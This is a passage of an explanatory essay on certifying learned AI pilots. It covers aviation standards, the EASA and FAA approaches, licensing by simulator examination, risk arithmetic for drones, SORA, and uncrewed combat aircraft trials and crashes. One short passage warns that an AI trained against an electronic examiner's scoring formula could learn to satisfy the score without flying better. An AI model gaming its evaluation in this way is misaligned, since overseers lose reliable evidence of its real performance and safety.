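Authorities usually leave the detailed methods to industry standards such as DO-178C. A joint committee of SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, has been writing a standard for machine learning since 2019, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), a presentation to the FAA, describes a draft that covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft but only supervised learning with frozen weights. Developers can't use the draft above level C. The committee describes this limit as protection against the uncertainties of a new technology, so it doesn't show that a level B network is impossible to assure.

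The first ballot produced about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* page still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. A second issue of the standard is meant to cover more methods, including reinforcement learning. The committee's study of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

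The level C limit might still allow a learned controller in some dangerous functions. ARP4754, the existing standard for whole aircraft systems, lets designers divide a function between independent parts. Even if failure of the whole function would be catastrophic, one part can meet level A while another meets only level C, provided that the second can't cause the catastrophe by itself. In principle, the level A part could be a hand-written guard and the level C part could be a learned controller.

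The designers would still have to show that the two parts are independent. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA won't lower the level of a learned component merely because it sits inside a larger system. They add that EASA will at first exclude learned components from levels A and B, and will accept only those trained offline by supervised learning. A combat-style policy trained by trial and error would therefore remain outside these limits even with a perfect guard.

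### The FAA's approach and the approvals so far

EASA has tried to write general guidance before approving products, while the FAA is starting with individual products and plans to generalise later. The FAA's 2024 roadmap calls for applicants to use existing safety processes wherever they work, and to begin with narrow, less critical functions. Like EASA, the FAA distinguishes a "learned" model, whose weights stay fixed, from a "learning" one that changes in service, and will initially consider only the first kind. It sees experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights as places to gain experience.

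When a product doesn't fit the existing rules, the FAA and the applicant agree on the necessary evidence in a document called an issue paper. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one for a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude. The function uses a small neural network in place of a calculation that takes much more computing power. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating conditions, an account of the data and training, and test results. The FAA approved the issue paper, which sets out how this evidence can satisfy its requirements.

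The function is level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow the recommendation. Collins chose it because a mistake would do little harm, which let both sides concentrate on the new kinds of evidence. Cofer, one of the three authors, works for Collins, so this is partly a company's account of its own success. The issue paper settles only how to demonstrate compliance and is not approval to install the network in an aircraft.

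Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues had previously matched a network that reads airport signs to the level D requirements. In *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), they redesigned the system for level C, one level higher, using two different networks so that one could compensate for the other's mistakes. Such duplication is less convincing for neural networks than for hardware. The study shows how a developer might argue for level C, but it doesn't show that an authority has accepted the argument.

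There is even less evidence of finished approvals. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals by the end of 2025. The agency's September 2026 conference paper lists its recent guidance, research and proposed rules but no approved product. The difference between the FAA and EASA also remains. Ryan (2026), in *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*, reports that leaders of the two agencies will hold regular reviews of certification pathways and flight deck automation.

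In its 2024 guidance, EASA observes that aviation's safety standards are pushing some applicants from machine learning back towards knowledge-based AI. This supports the claim that developers respond to the difficulty of certification, although these applicants did not respond quite as the claim predicts, because they changed the method and may have kept the same task.

Another response is to keep AI out of the aircraft. EASA's conference paper suggests that an AI tool used by an approved organisation may need no qualification if its output is fully and independently verified. That would favour an arrangement like the one for the spacecraft docking designs.

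### An emergency landing system without learning

Regulators have approved software that takes over from the pilot completely. In 2020 the FAA certified Garmin's Autoland on the Piper M600, a single-engine turboprop. If the pilot collapses, a passenger can activate the system by pressing a button, or it can activate itself. It chooses an airport based on weather, terrain, fuel and runway length, reports what it is doing to air traffic control, lands, stops on the runway and shuts down the engine.

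Autoland chooses a runway and lands the aircraft using conventional programmed logic instead of a learned policy. Engineers can write down how it should compare two runways and test that the code does so. Autoland was first used in a real emergency in December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure over Colorado. The two pilots were conscious but left the system in control, and it landed the aircraft near Denver.

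So a high degree of automation doesn't by itself prevent approval, even when lives depend on it. But comparing Autoland with AI pilots doesn't isolate the effect of learning, because Autoland is also much easier to justify. It normally takes over when nobody aboard can fly the aircraft, so it would save lives even if it sometimes failed. Its designers mainly have to make sure it doesn't interfere with a healthy pilot. An AI pilot in everyday passenger service would have to be at least as safe as the capable crew it replaced, on every flight.

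### Licensing an AI pilot by examination

Nobody can trace a human pilot's decisions to written requirements, any more than an AI pilot's. Authorities license human pilots on the basis of training, experience and examinations, and re-examine them during their careers. *Trusting AI Pilots?*, from the University of Stuttgart's aircraft systems institute (ILS), proposes a similar process for AI, in addition to the usual software assurance.

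The researchers have built a flight school in a commercial simulator. They write each exercise, from basic manoeuvres to complex emergencies, in a formal language that software can read. An electronic instructor demonstrates the exercise for the AI pilot to imitate. An electronic examiner then scores the pilot on safety, stability, use of the controls, completion of the mission and economy. The examiner tracks the recent average and spread of the aircraft's deviations from the target. An aircraft that stays 80 feet too high has a large average deviation and little spread, while one that swings between 80 feet too high and 80 feet too low has an average deviation near zero but a large spread.

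The best argument for this approach is that it measures flying directly. Process assurance shows that the developers managed their data and training carefully, but a careful process can still produce a poor pilot. An electronic examiner can also set far more exercises than a human one, enough to support a much tighter upper bound on the failure rate, at least in the simulator.

The main objection to licensing AI pilots by examination is that examinations work for humans because examiners know a lot about people. An examiner who sees a candidate land well in a 10-knot crosswind can expect the candidate to cope with 11 knots, and so can judge many other landings from a few. Examiners can't make the same inference about neural networks, as the Go program KataGo's losses to a very weak opponent illustrate. Approving one network could also put the same hidden weakness in every aircraft of a fleet,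 whereas a human licence covers only one pilot.

The Stuttgart examiner also helps train the AI by sending feedback to its reinforcement learning system, so the AI could learn to satisfy the scoring formula without becoming a better pilot. The final examination would need exercises and measures that were not used in training.

The FAA raises a different objection in its roadmap, warning against treating AI as a person because responsibility has to stay with the people who design and develop it. Unlike a human pilot, who can lose a licence and a career for recklessness, software has nothing comparable to lose. Supporters of examinations could accept this and hold the manufacturer responsible for the result, since the test doesn't require treating the software as a person.

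The licensing proposal overlaps with EASA's process, which already requires performance tests on independent data. The Stuttgart researchers want software assurance as well as examinations. The examination could be particularly useful after retraining, which restarts the count of failure-free flights. An electronic examiner could repeat all the exercises for each new version and add new ones so that developers couldn't train for the test.

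## Choosing tasks where a poor decision is affordable

Testing, proof, guards and examinations are meant to make an AI pilot fail less often, or to show that it does. A developer who can't get the failure rate low enough can instead look for tasks where each failure does less harm.

### How often a pilot can afford to fail

Suppose an operator will accept an average loss of L per flight, and each failure costs C. The highest tolerable chance of failure per flight is then

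p = L / C

An operator who can afford to lose an average of $100 a flight can accept a 1 in 200 chance of losing a $20,000 drone on each flight. If each flight earns $300 after other costs, the operator still makes money at that loss rate.

Now suppose an AI pilot with the same failure rate flies an aircraft with 100 people aboard, and each failure kills them all. On average, it would kill one person every two flights. If we value a life at $10 million, purely for illustration, the average loss is $5 million a flight. Reducing that to $100 would require a failure rate of at most one in 10 million flights, a limit 50,000 times stricter than the drone's. By the rule of three, the drone's developer needs about 600 flights without a failure to show that its pilot meets the limit, while the airliner's developer needs about 30 million.

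Authorities don't certify airliners this way, and their limits are even stricter. If each flight lasts two hours, one failure in 10 million flights is one in 20 million hours, which is 50 times the rate the FAA allows for a single catastrophic failure condition.

The calculation also ignores who bears the loss. An owner can accept the risk of losing a drone, but can't accept the risk of death on behalf of the people below. Suppose one crash in 10,000 kills someone on the ground. This adds only $1,000 to the average cost of a crash, so the owner's calculation hardly changes, but the drones would kill one person every 2 million flights. Regulators therefore need a separate limit for deaths.

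### What makes a task forgiving

Many poor decisions cause no loss, because something corrects them first. For a task with n decisions an hour,

average loss per hour = n × e × (1 − r) × C

where e is the chance that a decision is poor, r is the share of poor decisions corrected in time, and C is now the average cost of the rest. A developer can estimate C by asking who or what a poor decision harms. The value of r depends on whether the error can be undone, whether a fallback exists and whether a person has time to step in.

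| Task | What a poor decision harms | Can the error be undone? | Fallback | Time for a person to step in | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing a drone | The drone | Rarely | None | None | Hundreds a second |
| Keeping a balloon over one area | Service to that area | Yes, by changing height | Hold the current height | Hours | One every few minutes |
| Moving a robot inside a space station | Equipment, at low speed | Usually | Stop the fans | Seconds | Several a second |
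| Searching a building by drone | The drone, and anyone who relies on its report | A crash, no; a missed room, by searching again | Return to the start | None if the radio link fails | Many a second in flight, a few reports per building |
| Playing the enemy in a pilot's simulator | The trainee's habits | Yes, by restarting | A scripted opponent | The whole exercise | Several a second |
| Advising a human | Whoever depends on that human | Until the human acts | The human's own judgement | Seconds to hours | A few an hour or more |
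| Flying cargo over empty land | The aircraft and cargo, rarely a person | Yes at height, rarely near the ground | Conventional autopilot | Minutes at height, if the link holds | Many a second |

Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos (2024), in *Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations*, propose a similar test. They grade each use by the worst harm it could do and by whether the human or the model has the final say, and they advise developers to pick the stricter grade when in doubt. They rate attitude control and air traffic control as highly critical. They rate crew allocation, runway scheduling and delay prediction, none of which involves flying an aircraft, as less critical.

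### Cheap mistakes and hidden ones

Drone racing does badly on every question except the first, but a low enough C can make up for that. The drones that beat human champions crashed often, and nobody could have stepped in, but when a drone crashes behind a safety net, the only loss is the drone.

A poor decision also does little harm when steering a balloon, but for a different reason. A stratospheric balloon can't steer sideways, so its controller changes height to find a wind blowing in a useful direction. Loon, a sister company of Google, used a learned controller for this in 2020. If the controller picks the wrong height in a wind of 10 metres a second, the balloon drifts 1.8 kilometres in three minutes. That hardly matters if the aim is to stay within 50 kilometres of a point, and the controller can then choose again.

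NASA's Astrobee robots use fans to move around inside the International Space Station, and the US Naval Research Laboratory flew a learned controller on one in 2025. A 10-kilogram robot moving at half a metre a second hits with about as much energy as a 1-kilogram bag dropped from 13 centimetres. If its fans stop, it drifts slowly instead of falling, and an astronaut can catch it.

Building searches show why developers should apply these questions to each kind of decision and not to the vehicle as a whole. In Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Hivemind Working Toward Resilient Intelligent Teams*, Shield AI's chief technology officer, Nathan Michael, describes small Nova drones exploring tunnels in Gaza. They soon lose their radio link, choose their own route and normally come back when the battery runs low. If one hits a wall, its owner loses a small drone. But if it wrongly reports that a room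 is empty, a soldier can walk in on an armed man and be killed. Such a report therefore needs much stronger evidence than a flying decision does, or a second check.

A simulated opponent can't hurt anyone during the exercise, but it can teach bad habits. A trainee who practised for months against the winner of the AlphaDogfight trials might copy its point-blank shots and ignore the danger from debris. An instructor who notices a fault can restart the exercise and explain it, so the risk comes mainly from faults that look like good flying.

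The harm from poor advice depends on what the advice is about. Poor advice about cruising height wastes some fuel, whereas poor advice about nearby traffic can cause a collision within seconds. Air traffic control has stayed cautious about automating either kind. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) write in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* that no system in service automates controllers' decisions. Current tools predict flight paths and point out possible conflicts without suggesting what to do.

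Controllers also learn to give instructions that keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction follows, which makes their own errors less dangerous. To climb one aircraft towards another's path, for instance, a controller first clears it only to 1,000 feet below the other. If the controller then forgets about it, the aircraft levels off safely. Designers of an AI adviser could require the same of its suggestions. Carvell and colleagues have human instructors grade software on the exercises that trainees take, in a simulator where mistakes endanger nobody. The two agents they describe use hand-written rules and numerical optimisation, so this work does not yet show how well a learned agent would do.

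### Why developers chose such work

From the beginning, Shield AI co-founder Brandon Tseng wanted AI to fly fighter jets. He says in The War Zone's *The Revolution Of AI-Enabled Autonomous Piloting With Shield AI’s Brandon Tseng* that, with no money, "we had to stair step our way there". He started with searching buildings because he knew the problem from his time as a Navy SEAL, and because close-quarters fighting kills so many soldiers. He doesn't say he chose it because mistakes would do less harm. But sending a drone in place of a soldier both protects the soldier and makes failure less harmful, so the two reasons are hard to separate.

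Robert Rose, chief executive of Reliable Robotics, told NBAA, the US business aviation association, that a prototype may fail in "one out of 100 missions", but a certifiable system for commercial service may fail only once "in 100 million hours". If a mission lasts an hour, the second standard is a million times stricter. His company flies cargo in New Mexico with conventional single-engine Cessna Caravans, and he agrees that the area suits future tests. The Caravans often fly at night or in cloud with one pilot, and he expects automation to make those flights much safer.

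Rose told NBAA, "We don't use AI on the airplane." The delivery company Zipline has a similar approach. Jon Hanlon, its director of maintenance and airworthiness, favours fixed code that draws on machine learning during development. He regards flying over thinly populated land and in separate airspace as temporary protections, and wants to prove that Zipline's aircraft are safe without them.

Wisk, by contrast, is developing pilotless air taxis to carry passengers over cities, where, its policy manager David Oord admits, "any accident will be front page news". He doesn't say how much of the software is learned, so Wisk is only a partial counterexample. Still, these interviews give limited support to the claim that developers of AI pilots choose forgiving tasks because dependability is hard to prove. Collins Aerospace gave that reason for its cruising-height adviser, but Tseng and Rose mainly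 talk about where automation would help most.

### How Europe adjusts the evidence to the risk

European drone rules include a procedure for calculating how much failure is tolerable, the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). EASA adopted version 2.5 on 29 September 2025 and included it in the June 2026 revision of its *Easy Access Rules for Unmanned Aircraft Systems*. The full text is in *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (EASA, 2025).

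SORA aims for fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. If a crash has a chance q of killing someone, the drone may therefore go out of control at most

1 / (1,000,000 × q)

times an hour. For the drone whose crashes kill once in 10,000, this is once in 100 hours. If its flights last half an hour, losing one in 200 just reaches the limit. Over a busy area where one crash in 100 kills someone, the limit would be once in 10,000 hours.

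Operators look up a ground risk class instead of estimating q themselves. The class depends on the drone's size and top speed and the number of people below, and each step up represents roughly ten times the risk. Operators then combine it with an air risk class, from *a* (almost no crewed aircraft) to *d* (many), to get an assurance level from I to VI. These levels are separate from the design assurance levels A to E used for larger aircraft.

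The table follows a drone up to 3 metres across, with a top speed of 35 metres a second, in air risk class *b*.

| Below the drone | People per km² | Ground risk class | Assurance level | Evidence about the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled ground | No outsiders | 1 | II | Designer's statement |
| Remote land | Under 5 | 3 | II | Designer's statement |
| Small farms | Under 50 | 4 | III | Designer's statement |
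| Homes on large plots | Under 500 | 5 | IV | EASA design verification report |
| Suburbs | Under 5,000 | 6 | V | EASA type certificate |
| Dense city | Under 50,000 | 7 | VI | EASA type certificate |
| Crowds | Over 50,000 | 8 | Outside SORA | Full certification |

The risk to other aircraft matters as much as the risk to people on the ground. Over remote land, the same drone would move from level II to level IV in air risk class *c*, and to level VI in class *d*. SORA does not cover operations that carry passengers.

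An operator can also make crashes less harmful. A parachute that EASA has verified to the highest standard can lower the ground risk class by two, taking the suburban flight from level V to level III. The national authority may then accept the designer's own claims about the rest. This is especially useful for a learned controller, because engineers can test a parachute by ordinary methods.

A drone approved on less evidence about the drone itself may need stronger evidence on other matters. If a dense city lies nearby, a drone approved at level II needs stronger proof that it will stay inside its permitted area, while one approved at level VI needs to meet only the basic containment standard.

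SORA's risk classes are the same for learned and programmed controllers. A learned controller might face extra questions at level II, where the guidance gives special advice on novel or complex designs with little operating experience. According to Unmanned Airspace, SORA 2.5 requires less evidence than before for most low-risk flights within the pilot's sight.

### The unfinished American rule

Part 107, the main US rule for small drones, dates from 2016 and covers aircraft of up to 55 pounds (Knobbe Martens, *Proposed FAA Rule to Allow Drone Operations Beyond Visual Line of Sight*). To fly beyond the pilot's sight, operators depend on what NBAA's *Long-Awaited Proposed BVLOS Drone Rule Published* (2025) calls "a web of waivers and exemptions". In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a general rule for such flights.

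The FAA's proposal limits the possible harm. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) lists a general ceiling of 400 feet, a top speed of 87 knots and a maximum weight of 1,320 pounds. Most of the operating requirements depend on population density, in five categories from remote areas to city centres. According to the law firm Pillsbury, manufacturers would declare that their drones meet industry standards instead of obtaining traditional airworthiness certificates, and operators could not fly over large open-air gatherings. DRONELIFE reports that the FAA would supervise operators more closely if they flew more drones in more complex surroundings.

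Europe and the United States thus agree that how much evidence a drone needs depends on the people below it. But the American rule still isn't final. *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that when the deadline passed on 7 December, the rule had been under White House review since 10 July.

### When every copy makes the same mistake

The calculation p = L / C uses averages, so it doesn't account for many failures happening at once. Suppose 1,000 drones fly once a day and each has a 1-in-200 chance of crashing. If the crashes are independent, the operator loses about five drones a day and almost never more than 15. Now suppose all 1,000 drones run the same network, which fails only in a kind of freezing fog that covers the region one day in 200. The average loss is still $100 a flight, but the operator loses nothing for months and then $20 million in one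 day.

Shared software can extend the problem across different aircraft. Tseng says about 90% of Shield AI's work carries over between aircraft, so a fault in the shared part could affect both a small quadcopter and a jet. EASA advises operators to look for common failures when several drones fly in relation to each other, as in a light show. A delivery fleet spread over a country may not fit that description, even if every drone runs the same model weights.

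Operators can limit the damage by giving an update to ten drones before the other 990, and by grounding the fleet after the first few unexplained crashes. Both measures work if the fault appears gradually, but neither would help in the fog. Tseng says the advantage of shared software is that "the fleet of aircraft always gets better", since a correction reaches every copy, though a new mistake does too.

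### When a person stops checking

Human checking raises r in the loss formula, but the checking may get worse as the software improves. Suppose an AI adviser makes one wrong suggestion in every 100 and its user catches 90% of the errors, so that one suggestion in 1,000 is an uncaught error. Developers then reduce the adviser's error rate to one in 1,000. The user now sees so few errors that they stop looking carefully and catch only 30%. About one suggestion in 1,400 is now an uncaught error, so a tenfold improvement in the software has reduced the harmful errors by only 30%.

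Tseng tells a story that illustrates the risk, although he means it as praise. During a demonstration of several drones, the engineer in charge of the flight was answering questions from about 20 customers when one asked whether he was also flying the aircraft. Nothing went wrong, but the engineer was responsible for the drones and was busy talking while they flew themselves.

Hanlon says one Zipline pilot may monitor up to six aircraft in the United States and more than 20 overseas, stepping in when, for example, the weather changes. A storm could affect all of them at once, and one person would have time to handle only a few. The fallback would then have to be automatic, such as a programmed return or landing.

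Supervisors can stay more alert if they have something to do. An operator could ask users to make their own choice before they see the advice, or include known errors in training exercises and measure how many the users catch. Both methods take time, and operators often buy the software to save time. If users miss many of the errors, the developer should calculate the risk as if nobody checked.

### Risks that other people bear

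A farmer under a drone delivery route has not agreed to any risk, unlike a racing team that accepts the loss of its drone. EASA expects people involved in a drone operation to give informed consent, and it sets its limit on deaths for everyone else. The limit matches the risk that crewed aviation already poses to people on the ground, which EASA treats as "socially acceptable".

This is a reasonable answer to the objection that bystanders never agreed to the risk, since nobody asks their permission to fly airliners overhead either. It is weaker for people who live in remote places. If an operator moves a cargo route from a town to empty land, the expected number of deaths falls, but the one family living under the new route may face a higher risk than anyone in the town did. The benefits may also go to customers far away. Zipline's delivery of medical supplies is easier to justify, because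 people near its routes may need those supplies.

The dispute over the American rule is partly about the same question. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, explains that some crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position would have to give way to drones, except around airports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. The private pilots' association AOPA wants drones to detect and avoid every aircraft, whatever equipment it carries. The FAA's proposal would make the drone's task easier by shifting some of the work of avoiding collisions to pilots who didn't choose to share the sky with it. The agency reopened public comments on this part of the rule in January 2026.

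### From easy work to dangerous work

Developers rarely want to stay with tasks where a poor decision does little harm. Michael says the first Nova drone took Shield AI about 36 months, while moving the software to the Firejet, a jet-powered drone, took three or four. Tseng has also discussed commercial aviation from 2030 with Boeing, Airbus and Embraer. Each move takes less engineering work, but the evidence needed becomes harder to gather as C rises.

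Total risk can grow with the number of flights, even if the task stays the same. An operator that makes ten flights a week and crashes once in 200 flights loses a drone every 20 weeks. At 10,000 flights a day, it would lose 50 drones a day. If one crash in 10,000 kills someone, the larger operation would cause a death every 200 days, although the risk per flight hour hasn't changed and may still meet SORA's limit.

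Regulators can slow this drift by approving operations instead of aircraft. Under SORA, an operator moving its flights from farmland to a suburb needs a new assessment and may need a type certificate. EASA also says operators in this category can't automatically take credit for the safety record of drones in its lowest-risk category.

An old flight record remains relevant if the controller's job stays nearly the same, as it does when a cargo aircraft flies the same kind of route over a town instead of a desert. But even a fleet that flew a million hours without losing control could only support a limit of about one failure in 333,000 hours, a rate 300 times higher than Rose's commercial standard allows.

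If the task changes, even a very long record may be of little use. Years of indoor flights can reveal loose cables, faulty sensors and software that crashes, and fixing those faults will help on any aircraft. But a drone that has searched 10,000 buildings has never had to decide whether to follow a retreating jet or save enough fuel to get home.

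## Uncrewed combat aircraft and the mistakes that cannot be accepted

Air combat is one of the hardest jobs an AI pilot could do, yet an air force may accept failures there that no airline could. Nobody is aboard, the aircraft costs less than a crewed fighter, and the enemy will destroy some of the fleet however well the software works. Planners call uncrewed aircraft attritable if they are cheap enough for their owner to accept losing some. But planners do not accept the deaths of people the aircraft might hit or attack by mistake.

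### When losing the aircraft matters little

Suppose the enemy shoots down an uncrewed aircraft on one sortie in 20, and its own software crashes it on one in 1,000. On average it lasts about

1 / (1/20 + 1/1,000) = 19.6 sorties

With perfect software it would last 20. An air force would gain more by making the aircraft harder to hit.

Combat losses can be much heavier than this. Ukrainian officers told RUSI, a British defence institute, that only about 10% of attacking drones reach well-defended Russian targets, according to Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. If about nine in ten drones already fail to arrive, an occasional software fault adds little to the losses.

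Software that crashes one aircraft per 1,000 sorties causes large losses in peacetime. If 150 aircraft each fly 100 training sorties a year, 15 crash each year, a tenth of the fleet. At $30 million each, that costs $450 million a year.

### Mistakes that cost more than the aircraft

An uncrewed aircraft can crash on people, collide with a crewed aircraft or attack the wrong target, and having no crew on board does not reduce the harm to others.

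Suppose an uncrewed wingman collides with the fighter it accompanies once every 10,000 flight hours. Such collisions add almost nothing to the number of drones the air force loses in a war. But a pilot who flies 200 hours a year with two such wingmen has a 4% chance of a collision each year, and a 33% chance over ten years.

Attacks on the wrong target are harder to prevent, because there are usually far more wrong targets than right ones. Suppose a recognition network correctly identifies 99% of military vehicles and mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for military ones. On a road with 10 military vehicles and 990 civilian ones, it will pick out about 10 of each, so half of its targets will be civilian. To reduce the civilian share to one target in 100, the network could mistake only about one civilian vehicle in 10,000.

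Developers need separate evidence for each kind of mistake, because a low crash rate does not indicate how often the aircraft would choose the wrong target.

### Collaborative Combat Aircraft in late 2026

The US Air Force's main programme for uncrewed fighters is Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA). In June 2026 the service ordered General Atomics' FQ-42 and Anduril's FQ-44 into production, with more than 150 aircraft due by the end of the decade. It eventually intends to field about 1,000, according to the Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*.

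The price is classified, but an official told reporters that it is at most about a third of an F-35's, or roughly $30 million, which is cheap only compared with a crewed fighter. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production* adds that the aircraft are meant to carry out strikes, reconnaissance and jamming with little direction from the pilots they accompany.

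The Air Force has given pilots control of uncrewed aircraft in small steps. In October 2025, an F-22 pilot used a tablet to command an older General Atomics drone (Defense One, *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight*, 2025). The following February, Military Times (2026) reported that a YFQ-42A with Collins Aerospace software had followed a ground operator's commands for more than four hours. Both new types flew beside crewed fighters that summer, but the fighters didn't control them. In September, Trevithick (2026) wrote in *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters* that real teaming trials were still to come.

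The first came in early October 2026, when an F-22 pilot gave high-level tactical directives to one YFQ-44A, whose software carried them out by flying manoeuvres and performing simulated combat tasks. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) quotes the Air Force's description of the pilot as an airborne "quarterback". The pilot decides what the drone should do and leaves the software to work out how. This frees the pilot to fly the F-22, but it means the drone can misinterpret an order. The flight involved only one drone and simulated combat, so it couldn't show how well a pilot would notice such mistakes while directing several aircraft and avoiding enemy missiles.

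The formation flight later that month involved several CCAs. Shield AI's Hivemind software also carried out tactics against other aircraft beyond visual range, according to Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*. Engineers can program such tactics, as they can formation flying. The largest evaluations so far, according to Aviation Week, involve four aircraft.

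### Buying flight and mission software separately

The Air Force buys the aircraft and the software that makes tactical decisions under separate contracts, a policy it calls "software sold separately". Bradley (2026), a former F-16 pilot who now works for Shield AI, explains the division in *Beyond the Airframe*. Flight autonomy, which he calls platform autonomy, keeps the aircraft stable and airworthy, while mission autonomy decides what the aircraft should do.

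To turn west and cut off an enemy, the mission software might request a heading of 270 degrees and a 6 g turn. The flight software works out how to move the control surfaces, and makes the turn gentler if 6 g would overstress the aircraft. The two communicate through a government-owned standard interface, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA).

The armed forces generally certify their own aircraft, and this arrangement makes that easier in one respect. As with run-time assurance, they can examine the flight software once and keep it fixed while developers retrain the mission software.

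The interface also reduces the number of checks. With mission software from six companies and two types of aircraft, engineers can check each of the eight products against the interface instead of checking all 12 pairings. They still have to fly the pairings to measure performance, since a plan that works in one aircraft may need a tighter turn than the other can make.

Flight software that only keeps the aircraft stable and within its limits will still carry out an AI pilot's attack on the wrong target. It will also fly into a crewed jet unless it can detect the jet and has the authority to turn away. Separating this software from the AI pilot therefore helps prevent some crashes, but it does not prevent bad decisions.

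The Air Force chose Anduril, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI to compete in the first of two six-month phases, and plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027. It will pay the full licence fee only if the software meets its needs, as judged by operators' feedback and combat performance. This gives companies a reason to make their software useful. It may give them less reason to prevent rare, dangerous faults, because a fault that occurs once in 10,000 hours probably won't appear before the Air Force chooses.

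Bradley writes that software built to the new standard can be upgraded in weeks. If four aircraft each fly two hours a day for three weeks without a failure, they accumulate 168 hours. By the rule of three, that is only enough to support an upper limit on the failure rate of one per 56 hours for that version.

### What DARPA is testing beyond visual range

DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) programme is developing AI pilots for fights between groups of aircraft beyond visual range. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* calls this the next step after mock dogfights, which AI systems now fly routinely.

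AIR has two parts. In one, researchers build simulation models that run quickly, estimate their own uncertainty and improve as new data come in. In the other, they develop agents that coordinate several aircraft when information is incomplete. DARPA planned to fly the agents on F-16s first and on uncrewed aircraft later.

The estimates of uncertainty matter because nobody can fire thousands of real missiles to find out how often they hit. Suppose a simulator gives a missile a 60% chance of hitting from a certain distance. In the simulator, an agent that fires two and turns for home would destroy the target 84% of the time. If the real chance is 30%, the target survives 49% of the time instead of 16%, and may chase the aircraft home. An agent trained across the plausible range of hit rates could learn to check whether the target was destroyed before turning away.

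A safety pilot in a dogfight can see the opponent and often recognise a dangerous manoeuvre. Beyond visual range, the consequences of a bad decision may take minutes to appear, and the pilot judging it has only the same incomplete sensor data as the software. Both problems are relevant to how well AI performs in combat and how trustworthy it is, questions that DARPA's James Valpiani called unsettled.

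In an Aerospace America article from about 2023, an analyst, an F-16 pilot and a computer scientist say the less visible aim of DARPA's earlier dogfighting programme was to learn what would lead human pilots to trust an AI wingman. They call measuring trustworthiness in complex combat "more art than science".

Researchers also need to measure trust and trustworthiness separately. A pilot may rely on a wingman because its last ten flights went well, even though ten good flights are weak evidence. Another may refuse to use a dependable wingman after seeing it make an odd but harmless turn. To find out whether pilots trust an agent the right amount, researchers would have to compare, in each kind of situation, how often pilots rely on it with how often it is right.

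### Crashes and failed trials in 2025 and 2026

On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after takeoff in California. It was a total loss, but nobody was hurt. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an autopilot that miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company changed the software and resumed flying on 21 May, after a joint review with the Air Force.

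The autopilot uses a conventional method called inversion, which starts from the desired motion and solves the equations of flight backwards to find the control movements that would produce it. Those equations include the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. If the software's figure for the centre of gravity of a 3,000-kilogram aircraft is off by 10 centimetres, level flight alone produces an unexpected twisting force of about 2,900 newton-metres, which pitches the nose up or down.

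General Atomics' standard autopilot had flown 9.3 million hours on slower drones that don't manoeuvre hard. For the fighter, engineers wrote a new one that could handle sharp turns without overstressing the aircraft. The new autopilot had flown only about 43 times, the company's president told Trimble (2026) in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, adding that "the customer says move quick, and we're moving quick." Even 43 flawless flights would have ruled out only failure rates above about 7% per flight.

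The fault was in flight autonomy, the part that is supposed to be easier to trust, and no published explanation mentions learned behaviour. A harder mission required new software with a short track record, which made the aircraft less dependable without any learning involved.

Other mishaps also had ordinary causes or no published cause. DroneXL (2025) describes a Ghost X helicopter drone that spun out of control and came down near soldiers during a US Army exercise. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports engine damage to Anduril's uncrewed fighter. Two of the company's Altius drones crashed in tests at a Florida air base, according to OODA Loop's *US defense firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*. The Jerusalem Post reports that Virtus, an attack drone from the German company Stark, failed trials in Kenya.

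| Date | Aircraft | What happened | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Ghost X | Crashed near soldiers in Germany | Rotor malfunction, according to Anduril |
| August 2025 | Anduril's uncrewed fighter | Engine damage before a planned flight | Mechanical fault |
| Autumn 2025 | Virtus | Missed on both attempts; one caught fire on impact | Battery malfunction for the fire, none for the misses |
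| November 2025 | Two Altius drones | One dived 8,000 feet into the ground, the other spiralled down | None |
| April 2026 | YFQ-42A | Crashed after takeoff | Programmed autopilot |

Anduril told Reuters that the documented incidents were "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests, and that the Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours. Without the total number of crashes, those hours don't give a failure rate.

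The table doesn't show that learned software is safer than rotors and batteries, because learned pilots have flown far less, usually with people watching. Their mistakes may also leave no wreckage. A drone that searches the wrong valley and comes home won't appear in a list of crashes, and an attack drone that chooses the wrong truck may be counted as a miss.

A British defence ministry source quoted in Resilience Media's *At Haraka Storm, failure is a 'feature, not a bug' for Stark* argues that developers who never see failures are probably not pushing hard enough. That makes sense on an empty range, where each crash may reveal a fault that engineers can fix, but the soldiers near the Ghost X had little to gain from the discovery of such a fault.

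### Automatic terminal guidance in Ukraine

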